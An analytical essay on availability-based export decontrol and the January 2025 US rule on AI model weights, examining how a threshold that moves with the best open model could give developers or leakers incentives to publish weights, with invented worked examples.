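# Availability-based decontrol as an incentive for leaks and pre-emptive open release

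## Why export rules exempt what is already available

Availability-based decontrol removes a licence requirement from a technology because people can already get it, or something as good, without a licence. States have long applied the idea to software, technical information and encryption products, and in January 2025 the US government wrote a version of it into a rule on artificial intelligence (AI) models. Under such exemptions, whoever makes a technology available, perhaps even unlawfully, may change what the state controls for other people. This oddity is old, but the AI rule made it more important.

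### Weights, licences and copies

A current AI model consists mainly of an architecture and weights. The architecture is a program that specifies which mathematical operations a computer performs on the user's input. The weights are a very large set of numbers that determine how much each operation counts. Developers train the model by feeding it large amounts of data while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the output.

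The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, explained why it controlled model weights. Architectures and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering, but producing a new set of weights for an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips and several months or more. A model produces meaningless output until it has trained weights. Anyone who holds those weights has the working model and can alter it, which makes it easier to remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with, say, a chemical weapon.

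The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the model's weights private and lets customers query it over the internet, while the developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download. The distinction has little to do with price or popularity, since millions of people can use a closed model every day while nobody outside the company has its weights.

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a licence before sending an item, software or technical information abroad or to foreign persons. In the United States, the main export controls on civilian technology are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country.

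How far this applies to AI is unsettled. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the American company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department lifted the restriction at the end of the month (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a foreigner's prompt probably exports nothing, since the user never sees the weights. Handing over the weights is much more clearly an export, because the weights and the architecture together are the whole functioning model.

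Decontrol is the removal of a licence requirement. A government may decontrol an item because it has turned out to be harmless or has lost its military importance. In availability-based decontrol, the government removes the requirement because others can now get the item, even though it may be as dangerous as when it was first listed.

With a physical product, that change is usually partial and slow. A state that regrets exporting a machine tool can stop shipping it, and someone still has to build each additional machine. Model weights are a file that ordinary computers can store, copy and send, and the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that after a single diversion it would be difficult to prevent further spread across the world. A terrorist group that obtained the file might keep the model's full abilities permanently. The developer has no way to recall the copies, because it does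 not know where they are and cannot make their holders delete them.

British guidance makes the same legal distinction. *When are items “decontrolled”?* (2022), from the university export-control association HEECA, explains that technology and software leave control once they are in the public domain, but physical goods do not. This makes sense because someone who reads published centrifuge drawings still has no centrifuge, while anyone with the right hardware can run a model once its weights are published.

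### The case for exempting what anyone can get

The older of the two standard reasons is that a control prevents no harm if the people it is meant to stop can get the item anyway. In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security applied this reasoning to AI models trained with less computing power than a set limit. It said controls on them "would be ineffective" because copies of their weights were already on computers around the world and foreign sources offered similar models.

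That reasoning also depends on who the control is aimed at and how good the substitute is. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* makes this point using marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by what is available. A state such as China may already have powerful closed models, so one more open model gives it little. A small group without such access may depend entirely on open models, so the same release could matter a great deal to it. A control can therefore be futile against one adversary and useful against another, but exempting the item lifts the control for both.

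The other reason is that a control on something everyone can get burdens only those who obey it. Law-abiding exporters lose time and sales to licence applications, while smugglers and foreign competitors carry on. In 2025 the bureau said it was exempting closed models weaker than the best open one to reduce the economic impact on their developers. It also argued that nobody bent on misuse would bother to steal a weaker closed model when they could download a stronger one for free.

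The two reasons appear together in most arguments about open weights. Tech Policy Press quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes (futility) and that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers (burden). A 2026 article in Just Security extends the burden argument to national strategy, arguing that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push users elsewhere in the world towards Chinese models.

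The futility argument is that a control achieves close to nothing. The burden argument is about who bears the costs, so it can be a reason to relax a control that still does some good. Critics mostly attack the futility argument. The Tech Policy Press article quotes Peng but disagrees, arguing that a mandatory safety review is ineffective unless the government can ban the models that fail it, so somebody has to find a way to restrict dangerous open-weight models. It seems right that a leaky control can still be useful, since it may delay access or keep a model off the convenient platforms where most people would find it. But a way to restrict open models is hard to find, and few options remain after publication. Just Security expects export controls on open models to be porous and would instead assess each model's risks before publication to decide how its developer may release it.

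A third justification is the protection of speech and of free access to information. The Harvard Law Review essay interprets the American exemption for published material as a codification of these First Amendment values. On this view, even a control that worked perfectly would be objectionable, because it would cover things the public is already free to read.

### Four kinds of availability test

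Rules put these reasons into law through availability tests, which exempt an item because people can already obtain it or a comparable one. Four kinds of test matter here, and they differ a good deal in what they exempt.

The simplest is publication of the item itself. Under section 734.7(a) of the EAR, whose current text is in the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* (the eCFR is the US government's online edition of its regulations), unclassified technology or software counts as published when it has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Published material falls outside the EAR altogether. The section lists ways of getting there:

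- subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy the information
- libraries and other public collections
- unlimited distribution at conferences, seminars or trade shows that the interested public can attend
- posting on a public website, or unlimited distribution in any other form
- submission of a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to certain recipients, such as journal editors or conference organisers, with the intention that it will become public if they accept it

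The last item is more generous than British guidance. HEECA warns exporters that intending to publish controlled data does not put it in the public domain, and that exporting the data before publication may break the law. The American text also does not specify who has to do the publishing, which leaves open whether a leak counts. Under its exceptions, some published encryption software stays controlled, as do certain files that a machine can use directly to produce a firearm.

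Mass-market sale is a different test, and its best-known form comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in which some forty states agree on common lists of arms and dual-use technologies to control. The lists take effect only when each state puts them into its own law. The General Software Note in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) exempts software on any of three grounds. One is that the software is in the public domain. Another is that shops sell it from stock without restriction, whether over the counter, by mail, online or by telephone, and users can install it without substantial help from the supplier. The third, which is unrelated to availability, is that the software is the minimum executable code needed to install, operate, maintain or repair an item whose export the authorities have already approved.

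Encryption software cannot use the retail route in that general note. It has a stricter route, the Cryptography Note, which also covers hardware. Hong Kong's version, published in its Trade and Industry Department's *Information Security*, keeps the requirement that the product be on unrestricted retail sale and adds that its cryptographic function must be hard to change. The drafters had in mind products such as an ordinary disk-encryption program from an online shop. In the United States, according to an outline by the Bureau of Industry and Security, mass-market encryption products move to a separate category, while publicly available encryption items can fall outside the regulations entirely.

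Because of the condition about changing the function, wide availability alone does not exempt the product. An open-weight model would have trouble meeting such a condition, since anyone who holds the weights can modify them. Section 734.7(a) contains no similar condition.

Foreign availability means that a comparable item can be obtained abroad from sources the controlling state does not govern. Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, an item meets the test if a country can in fact get it from a non-US source, in comparable quality and in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. A US manufacturer that has been refused a licence can submit a foreign rival's catalogues and articles from the trade press as evidence that its would-be customer can buy the same thing elsewhere. Under this procedure, nothing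 changes unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that the item is available abroad, and even then the President can keep the control in place.

The remaining test is whether something at least as good as the exporter's product is already in public hands, whoever made it and wherever they live. The clearest example is in the 2025 model-weight rule, which required no licence for closed models less capable than the best published model. Such a test creates a moving threshold, a control limit that rises as the best openly available item improves. The government announced the rule's rescission in May 2025 and formally removed it in November 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also confirms that the rule was never enforced.

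| Test | Example | What it frees | Automatic or by official decision | Who can trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of the item | Section 734.7(a) of the EAR | The published item only | Automatic | Anyone able to publish it (leaks are a disputed case) |
| Mass-market sale | Wassenaar Cryptography Note | Each product that meets the conditions | Automatic on the wording of the note; national law may add steps | A seller who puts the product on open retail sale |
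| Foreign availability | Part 768 of the EAR | One refused export, or every item of the listed type | Official decision | A foreign supplier creates the facts and any interested party may file a claim, but the Secretary decides |
| Best available item | The 2025 model-weight rule | Every closed model below the best published one | Largely automatic; exporters could classify their own models | Anyone, anywhere, who publishes a better model |

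### One upload under each test

Applying all four to the same example shows how they differ. Suppose five companies each have a closed model that they may not export without a licence. A stranger then posts the weights of a sixth model, better than any of the five, on a public website.

A publication test would free the sixth model from control, assuming that the posting counts as publication, but the other five would stay controlled. A mass-market test would not free those five either, because each product has to qualify by its own sales. A foreign availability test would have no immediate effect. If the stranger is abroad, one of the five companies might file a claim. Officials would then ask whether the posted model is comparable and whether the control has become ineffective, and they might reject the claim.

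Under a best-available-item test, all five models become exempt from export controls at once, even though none of the five companies has released anything and no official has made a decision. Each company still has exclusive access to its weights, keeps the commercial value of that exclusivity, and may now send the weights to an overseas data centre without asking permission.

Three features combine to produce this result, and the effect shrinks if any one of them is missing. First, the test is automatic, so nobody can refuse decontrol. Second, it frees a whole class, so companies that gave up nothing also benefit. Third, anyone can trigger it, so the state cannot keep the threshold in place by supervising only the companies it licenses. It would have to supervise everybody with a good model, including foreigners and people who stole one. The publication test has the first and third features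 but lacks the second, so a publisher frees only what it has given away. Publishing can still be worthwhile, because a developer who expects a licence requirement for its own model can escape it by posting the weights first. This is the simplest form of pre-emptive release, which means publishing something in order to make an expected restriction pointless or inapplicable.

The claim that publishers can move the threshold can be true even if they don't publish for that purpose. A company that publishes a model to win customers moves the threshold just as far as an activist who publishes one in order to move it.

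The case against such rules is that they would create some of the availability they are designed to follow. When a rule automatically frees every model no better than the best published one, whoever publishes a better model decides what stays controlled for everyone else, whatever the motive. Some people who could publish or leak a model would gain from that decision, so the rule gives them a reason to do it that they would not otherwise have.

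## A threshold that rises with the best open model: the US rule of January 2025

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of its 41 pages concern the export of AI chips. It covers model weights in a few pages of Part III of the preamble and in one new entry, 4E091, on the Commerce Control List, which lists items that may need an export licence. Note 2 to that entry contains the moving threshold. The preamble describes the threshold differently, and the difference affects how much an open release would have changed for everyone else.

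### The control on closed weights

Entry 4E091 covered the weights of any AI model whose developer had used 10²⁶ or more operations to train it. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained how to count them. In a simple network, each weight takes part in two operations when the network processes a piece of training data, and in four more when the algorithm works backwards through the network to correct its errors. The total is therefore

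operations = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of data. For example, training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion fragments of text takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or about 1.02 × 10²⁶, which is just over the limit. Later fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and cleaning the data did not.

The bureau used this count as a proxy for a model's ability. It acknowledged a dispute about whether extra weights or extra data help more, but found general agreement that, with a fixed architecture, more computation goes with better performance. It also promised to consider better measures in the future. It set the limit at 10²⁶ because government experts expected models trained with that much computation to make dangerous activities significantly easier. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on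 AI* (2025), the bureau did not believe that any existing model met the entry's criteria, though it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

A developer with a closed model above the limit needed a licence to send the weights to any country, and the bureau would normally refuse one for most of the world. The main exception was for recipients based in the United States or in eighteen partner countries and territories, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, who could receive the weights without a licence if they met strict security conditions. The control also applied to foreign developers who had trained a model on chips covered by American rules. It did not restrict online access, so a customer in Brazil could still query the model over the internet.

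Publishing a model's weights could also lower the operation count of later models trained on its output. Developers often train a new model partly on text generated by an older one. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from one such model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the older model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it too. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a new model on data from a closed model that took 8 × 10²⁵. The total is at least 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the new model needs a licence. If the older model's owner had already published its weights, the 8 × 10²⁵ would not count, and the new model would probably not need a licence.

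### Published weights and the models built on them

Note 1 excluded weights from the entry if they were published in the sense of section 734.7(a), however many operations had gone into them.

The bureau argued that, for now, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. Small research groups could use them to study safety, small companies had built translation applications on them, and governments could examine them for dangers. The bureau also knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because closed developers had private algorithms that got more ability out of the same computing power. It said it would keep watching the risks, which left it room to control open weights later.

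As a result, an American developer needed a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse, to place one guarded copy of its weights with an Indian company, but needed none to post the same weights on a public website. The security guidelines for approved data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), had the same gap. They required vetted staff, dedicated storage devices and limits on how fast data could flow out through any connection to the weights, but exempted the "intentional publication" of weights from these requirements. Theft is not intentional publication by the owner, but Notes 1 and 2 omit the word "intentional".

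Note 1 also freed some closed models that a developer had made by training a published model further. The bureau wanted people to be able to fine-tune open models without coming under the control. Summaries of the rule disagree about how much extra training it allowed:

| Source | Fixed allowance (operations) | Percentage allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Note 1, the regulatory text | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 25% |
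| Preamble | 2 × 10²⁵ | 25% |
| WilmerHale | 10²⁵ | 10% |

In each version the higher of the two allowances applied. The figures in Note 1 had legal force and also fit the rest of the entry best. If the percentage refers to the original model's training, as it does in the data-centre guidelines, it would overtake the fixed allowance at 10²⁶, where the control on closed models began, because 25% of 10²⁶ is 2.5 × 10²⁵.

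This allowance also exempted models that the public could not download. Suppose an open model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and a company adds 2 × 10²⁵ of its own and keeps the improved weights private. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would normally require a licence, but Note 1 removes the requirement. The improved model may be better than every published one, so a hostile government might well want to steal it. The argument that controls are futile when everyone already has the item does not apply to it. The allowance also grew with the open model. If the open model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could add 10²⁶ of its own, which equals the entry's limit for a whole model.

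### Closed models behind the best open one

Note 2 covered closed models that were not derived from a published one. According to the preamble, the bureau would require no licence for a closed model that was "less powerful" than the most powerful open-weight model. This exemption would spare developers the cost of licensing, and the bureau justified it by arguing that thieves would have "no incentive to divert" the weaker model.

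That argument works for a thief who wants general ability, but it is less convincing when a model is behind overall and ahead in one area. A closed model might do worse than the best open one on general tests and still be the best available at designing proteins, which would give a group that wanted to make a pathogen a strong reason to steal it. Note 2 measured ability by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), which can hide that kind of strength.

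The bureau considered the risk of people stealing weights, but in Part III it did not discuss whether the exemption might also give somebody a reason to publish them.

The preamble compares the abilities of the closed and open models, but the text of Note 2 compares training operations. Note 2 exempted a closed model from control if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than the number "needed" to train a model as capable as the best published one. Officials were to estimate that number from the most efficient published training methods. The closed model's own test results are therefore irrelevant under Note 2.

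If C is the number of operations used to train the closed model and T is the number needed to match the best published model, the exporter needed a licence when

C ≥ max(10²⁶, T)

As long as T is below 10²⁶, Note 2 has no effect, because the entry does not cover models that small. Once T passes 10²⁶, every further increase exempts more closed models from control.

Law firms that summarised the rule for clients described its test differently. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg followed the preamble, writing that closed models less powerful than the most advanced open ones were not controlled, even above 10²⁶ operations. WilmerHale measured a model's power by the number of operations needed to train it, which merges the two comparisons. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* observed that Note 2 allowed the scale to "float upwards" with published models.

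### An efficient open model under both readings

The two readings can be far apart, as an example with invented numbers shows. Heron, the best open model in the world, scores 80 on the aggregate benchmark. Its developer found an unusually efficient training method and used only 5 × 10²⁵ operations. With the methods that other researchers had already published, reaching 80 would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

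Two companies have closed models they want to send abroad. Alder scores 75 and took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Birch scores 90 and took 1.2 × 10²⁶, thanks to private methods.

Suppose Heron's developer publishes both the weights and the training method. Under the preamble, Alder needs no licence because it is weaker than Heron, and Birch needs one because it is stronger. Under Note 2, T is only 5 × 10²⁵, because that is now enough to train a model as good as Heron. This is below the entry's ordinary limit, so Note 2 exempts no one, and both Alder and Birch need licences.

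Suppose instead that the developer publishes the weights but keeps the method secret. The three models are as capable as before, so the results under the preamble don't change. But under Note 2, officials have to use the older published methods, so T is 3 × 10²⁶. Alder and Birch each used fewer operations than that, so both are free of control.

| Closed model | Benchmark score | Operations | Preamble | Note 2, Heron's method published | Note 2, Heron's method secret |
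|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 75 | 2 × 10²⁶ | Free | Licence needed | Free |
| Birch | 90 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Licence needed | Licence needed | Free |

Birch is the more worrying case. It is far better than anything the public can download, so a thief would gain a lot by taking it, and the bureau's argument about diversion doesn't justify decontrolling it. Birch is not a strange exception either, because the bureau believed that closed developers were using private algorithms to get more out of each operation, so their models could be ahead of the best open one and still have a C below T.

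Alder has the opposite problem, because the company still has to apply for a licence even though anyone can download a better model. The bureau said it wanted to reduce that burden. Efficient open models are possible, since the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong one that same month, trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

The example also suggests that publishers would have had more influence over the threshold by publishing less. Releasing the weights but withholding the method raises T to 3 × 10²⁶, while releasing both leaves it unchanged. The drafters probably did not intend this.

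Lawyers would have started from Note 2, because the notes were part of the regulation and the preamble could only help to interpret them. Note 2 was also more practical than a direct comparison of ability, because a company knows how many operations it used, whereas a test score depends on how hard the tester tries to get the best out of the model. An exporter that wanted an exemption might have tried to make its model look weak on tests, but this would not have helped under Note 2.

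### Who would have worked out the number

The preamble assigned the comparison of models to the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models. Under Note 2, exporters could either classify their own models, relying on guidance from the bureau or on any technical opinions the institute and the department had issued, or ask the bureau to classify them. ArentFox Schiff advised clients who were worried about self-classification to ask the bureau.

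Note 2 was hard to apply. Somebody had to choose the benchmarks, decide which published model was the most advanced and estimate how many operations it would take to match it. Nobody would repeat a training run of that size to find out, so the estimate would have had to come from trends in published research. A developer could also have raised an open model's score by training it on questions like those in the tests.

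This made the exemption less automatic. Decontrol after a release did not require an official's approval, and nobody could keep a control in place as the President can under the foreign availability procedure. But until officials published guidance or an opinion, a careful exporter would probably have had to file a request and wait. Officials could therefore have delayed decontrol or estimated T cautiously. They could not have refused on the ground that a model was dangerous, because danger was not part of the test in Note 2.

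A higher T would have loosened more than the controls on exporting weights, because other parts of the January 2025 rule also referred to entry 4E091. Data-centre operators with special approval to install American chips abroad could not train a 4E091 model outside the United States and the partner countries without permission. Companies that bought chips under one of the licence exceptions had to promise not to rent them to outsiders for training such a model. If those provisions followed the notes, which is the most natural reading, publishing a sufficiently advanced model would also have allowed companies to train larger closed models in more places.

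### Whether the threshold could fall again

As training methods improve, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability tends to fall. To give exporters certainty, the bureau added that T "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Without this provision, T would have fallen too, and a model that an exporter could freely export in March might have needed a licence in June.

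In the example, this means the order of events matters. Suppose Heron's developer first publishes only the weights, and T rises to 3 × 10²⁶. A year later the developer publishes the method as well. Matching Heron now takes only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but T is not allowed to fall, so Alder and Birch still need no licence. If the developer had published everything on the first day, both would have needed licences, even though the public ends up with the same weights and method either way.

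A broader interpretation would avoid this. Perhaps officials were supposed to ignore Heron's new method from the beginning, so that T would be 3 × 10²⁶ in either case. Alder would then be free, as the preamble intended, but so would Birch, and the phrase "most efficient published methods" would have little effect. The wording does not settle which interpretation is right.

Withdrawing the open model would probably not have lowered the threshold either. Note 2 referred to the most advanced model that "has been" published, which most naturally includes a model its developer later withdrew. Other people would already have copies by then.

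The bureau itself could have amended the entry quickly, since export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public first. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a particular company, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. But a lower threshold would have applied only to future exports, not to weights that companies had lawfully sent abroad while the threshold was higher.

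### Seventeen weeks, then no enforcement

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it was abandoning the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had told enforcement staff not to apply it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The department complained that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It did not mention the moving threshold, and the guidance it issued the same day was about chips, according to Akin's summary, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

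Formal repeal took another year and a half. The bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew the draft in March (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). The government's published agenda had listed only "portions" of the January 2025 rule for rescission, so for a time it was unclear whether the control on model weights would survive.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the non-enforcement announcement at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued that May, confirmed that the January 2025 rule was still legally in effect. It also concluded that a blanket decision not to enforce a regulation is itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters, including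 those with advanced model weights, to keep checking their transactions against the January 2025 rule, because the government has five years to act on a violation.

The repeal came in a rule that was mainly about remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as 19 November 2026, and Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) describes the new rule as the formal repeal of the January 2025 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention model weights. But entry 4E091 existed only because of the January 2025 rule, so it appears to have been repealed too.

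Entry 4E091 was therefore in legal force for about 22 months, but the government never made anyone comply with it. The moving threshold never determined whether a company could export a model. Companies published many open models during those months, but none of these models could have freed anyone from a control that the government was applying. At most, a very cautious exporter might have welcomed a higher threshold as protection against later enforcement. The rule's history therefore provides no evidence about whether a moving threshold leads people to publish or leak more models.

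## The incentive argument, premise by premise

The January 2025 rule was never enforced, so the argument that a moving threshold makes people publish more has to rest on reasoning about who gains from decontrol and whether they have anything to publish.

Part of the argument appeared in print soon after the rule. Writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Harithas (2025) pointed out in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that weights trained on American-controlled chips came under US export controls unless the developer made them public. Publication was therefore an "escape hatch" that gave countries in the rule's middle tier, such as India and Singapore, an incentive to lean towards open models.

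This version of the argument covers only developers who remove controls on their own models by publishing them. It leaves out leakers and the closed models that a moving threshold decontrols for other companies. It also applies to fewer developers than it seems to. Harithas reads the rule as aiming to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule put at 10²⁶ operations. A model below that limit was not controlled, so its developer had no controls to avoid by publishing it.

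The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noticed that the thresholds for closed models would rise automatically. The fuller argument, with its four premises and model of a distributor's choice, is a reconstruction from these remarks and the text of the rule. All the sums of money in it are invented.

### Four premises and two conclusions

1. What the rule controls depends on what people have distributed.
2. People whom the regulator cannot reach, or who are willing to break its rules, can distribute.
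3. Nobody can undo a distribution.
4. Some of the people who could distribute would gain from decontrol.

The first three premises are enough to show that, whatever their motives, distributors have rule-setting power, meaning they can change what is controlled for others.

It doesn't follow that anyone will distribute more than before. Such an increase is the incentive effect, and it depends on the fourth premise being true of people who can act on it. A company that would profit from decontrol but has no model worth publishing can't contribute to the effect unless it can pay somebody who has one. The gain must also be large enough to change the decision about whether to distribute.

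It helps to keep the two conclusions separate, because an objection to one may not apply to the other. Evidence that leakers have other motives counts against an incentive effect among leakers, but it does not change their power to set the rules. The remedies also differ. A government could try to discourage leaks with heavier penalties, but these would not deter a foreign company that publishes for ordinary commercial reasons.

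### How much one release decides

A single release may change less than the first premise suggests. If regulators control closed models because of what those models can do in biology, the release of an open coding model is not a good reason to lift the controls.

That is sensible, but the 2025 rule instead compared models by an aggregate of benchmarks. Suppose the aggregate is a plain average of three tests. An open model scores 90 in coding, 90 in mathematics and 40 in biology, which averages 73. A closed model scores 65, 65 and 85, which averages 72. Under the preamble, the closed model counts as less powerful and needs no licence, although its biology score is more than double the open model's. The objection would be stronger against a rule that compared models one ability at a time.

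However, at any moment only the holders of a model better than the best open one have this rule-setting power, because releasing any other model changes nothing. Under the preamble, they can free closed models from control only up to the level of the model they publish. The limit is looser under Note 2, where a secret training method can free a closed model that is stronger than the published one, as happened to Birch in the earlier example.

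A different difficulty for the second premise is that American regulators can reach well beyond American territory. The 2025 rule also covered foreign developers' closed weights, because the Bureau of Industry and Security found that many of them were training on chips made with American technology. Khawam argues that export controls can still work on open models if the government applies them at the right chokepoints, and chips are an obvious candidate. Restricting chips can at least delay foreign developers who might otherwise overtake the best open model.

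Delay is probably the most it can achieve. The bureau expected foreign sources to keep offering increasingly powerful models, and it cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries. Weights can also leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA model did in 2023. The 2025 rule exempted all published weights, so an American company could have moved the rule's threshold lawfully by publishing weights from within the United States. For that rule, the second premise could be stated more strongly.

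The third premise is true of files, since nobody can recall the copies, but it is less true of rules. The bureau could have amended its rule quickly after an unwelcome release, perhaps by replacing the moving threshold with a fixed one.

So a distributor can set the rule only until officials respond. That may still be long enough to matter, because weights that companies export in the meantime stay abroad. Officials who want to restore the control must also explain why it is worth having when anyone can download a similar model, and the exemption was created because there was no good answer. If they want to restrict the open models themselves, the First Amendment may limit what they can do. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but still recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

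### When decontrol changes a decision

Suppose someone holds weights whose release would move the threshold. Let b be the holder's net benefit from releasing them, leaving aside export law. It includes new customers, reputation and the satisfaction of acting on principle, minus sales lost by giving the model away. Let p be the probability of punishment and F the loss to the holder if punished, so the expected penalty is pF. Let d be the value to the holder of the decontrol that follows.

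If the rule has no availability test, the holder releases the weights when b is greater than pF. If it has one, the holder releases them when b + d is greater than pF. The test therefore changes the decision only when

b < pF < b + d

Anyone whose b is above pF would release without the test, and anyone whose b + d is below pF will not release even with it. The test changes the decision only when d covers a gap between b and pF. That gap may be tiny or enormous, so a large d is neither necessary nor sufficient. The model measures every motive on a single scale, which is crude for a person who faces prison, but it shows where to look for an effect.

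| Holder of the weights | b | pF | d | Releases without the test | Releases with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaker | $50,000 | $200,000 | $10,000 | No | No |
| Foreign developer | $30 million | $0 | $0 | Yes | Yes |
| Domestic first mover | −$4 million | $0 | $6 million | No | Yes |

**The leaker** is an engineer at a closed developer who would pay $50,000 to see the weights made public, partly on principle and partly for the admiration of friends online. Getting caught would mean a lost career, a lawsuit and perhaps prison, which the engineer would pay $1 million to avoid. The chance of getting caught is 20%, so the expected penalty, pF, is $200,000. The engineer would also pay $10,000 to see export controls loosened. That brings the total benefit of leaking to $60,000, less than a third of the expected penalty.

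The availability test would change this engineer's decision only if the chance of getting caught were between 5% and 6%. The engineer would leak regardless of the test if the chance were lower, and stay quiet regardless if it were higher. This supports the common-sense objection that leakers seldom think about export law. Most of them probably have a d close to zero, and a d that small affects the decision only within a very narrow range of probabilities.

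Some people do publish secrets to weaken secrecy. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it. They believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, and thought undermining it was worth the risk of helping more countries build the bomb. An engineer with similar feelings about AI would have a d much higher than $10,000. But the magazine's staff had no promise that publication would loosen the controls on other people's secrets, so their b alone was evidently high enough for them to publish. The same may often be true of people with strong convictions, in which case an availability test adds little to their motive.

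A foreign intelligence service that has stolen a model faces almost no penalty, but it normally wants to keep the weights to itself, so b is negative. It might still gain from decontrol if American companies then moved better models to data centres that were easier to steal from. That would be an indirect way to steal a model, though, and the service would have to give up a secret it already has.

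**The foreign developer** publishes its models to attract customers, which is worth $30 million to it. American law does not punish it for publishing, and it gains nothing from American companies' export rights. The rule therefore gives it no added incentive to publish, but its releases still raise the threshold.

For some foreign developers, d would be negative, because decontrol allows American competitors to sell their weights in the same markets. This developer would still publish with a d of −$5 million. Another developer with the same d and a b of only $3 million would not, although it would have published under a rule without the test. The test can therefore prevent a release as well as cause one.

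An Indian company that has trained a very large model on American chips comes closer to what Harithas had in mind. It would need a licence to send its own closed weights to a customer in Brazil, and it could remove that requirement by publishing them. Publishing would also let the company run the model wherever it likes, but the customer could then download the model for free, and the company would lose the income from being the only seller. Publishing to avoid the licence requirement is therefore attractive mainly to companies that earn their money from services built around a model.

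**The domestic first mover** is an American company that owns both Heron and Birch, the efficient model and the stronger one from the earlier example, and has kept both closed. Publishing Heron would lose it $4 million more in sales than it would gain in reputation, so without the test it keeps Heron closed. With the test, it can raise the threshold to 3 × 10²⁶ operations by publishing Heron's weights while keeping the training method secret. Birch took only 1.2 × 10²⁶, so it would no longer need a licence. If exporting Birch earns $500,000 a month and the company expects this to last a year, d is $6 million. Publishing Heron then leaves the company $2 million ahead, so the rule causes the release.

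The company has to export Birch for more than eight months to recover its $4 million. If the bureau amends the rule after six months, d is only $3 million and the company would have done better to leave Heron closed. Similarly, if another company is going to publish an equally good model in six months, the first mover pays the full cost of raising the threshold but benefits only for those six months. The regulator's ability to amend the rule may therefore weaken the incentive effect even more than it weakens rule-setting power, because the company must decide before it knows how long the benefit will last.

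The 2025 rule gave companies other ways to benefit from publishing a model. A company could have published a basic version and exported a private, improved version under the training allowance in Note 1. It could also have published an old model to lower the operation count of a newer model trained on the old one's output.

Penalties may outweigh d for employees and for anyone else the authorities can find and prosecute. They don't deter a company from publishing its own weights, because that is lawful. The company is deterred only if the sales it would lose outweigh d.

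### Who would value decontrol

The first mover's $6 million depends on the company having valuable exports that only the licence requirement prevents. American developers might not have had many such exports, since they could already sell online access anywhere and, under the main licence exception, keep weights in their own secure data centres in most countries. They could not easily give a copy of the weights to a customer based outside the partner countries, such as an Indian bank or a Gulf ministry that wanted to run the model on its own machines. But the bureau believed that developers kept their most advanced closed weights to themselves, so such deals may have been rare.

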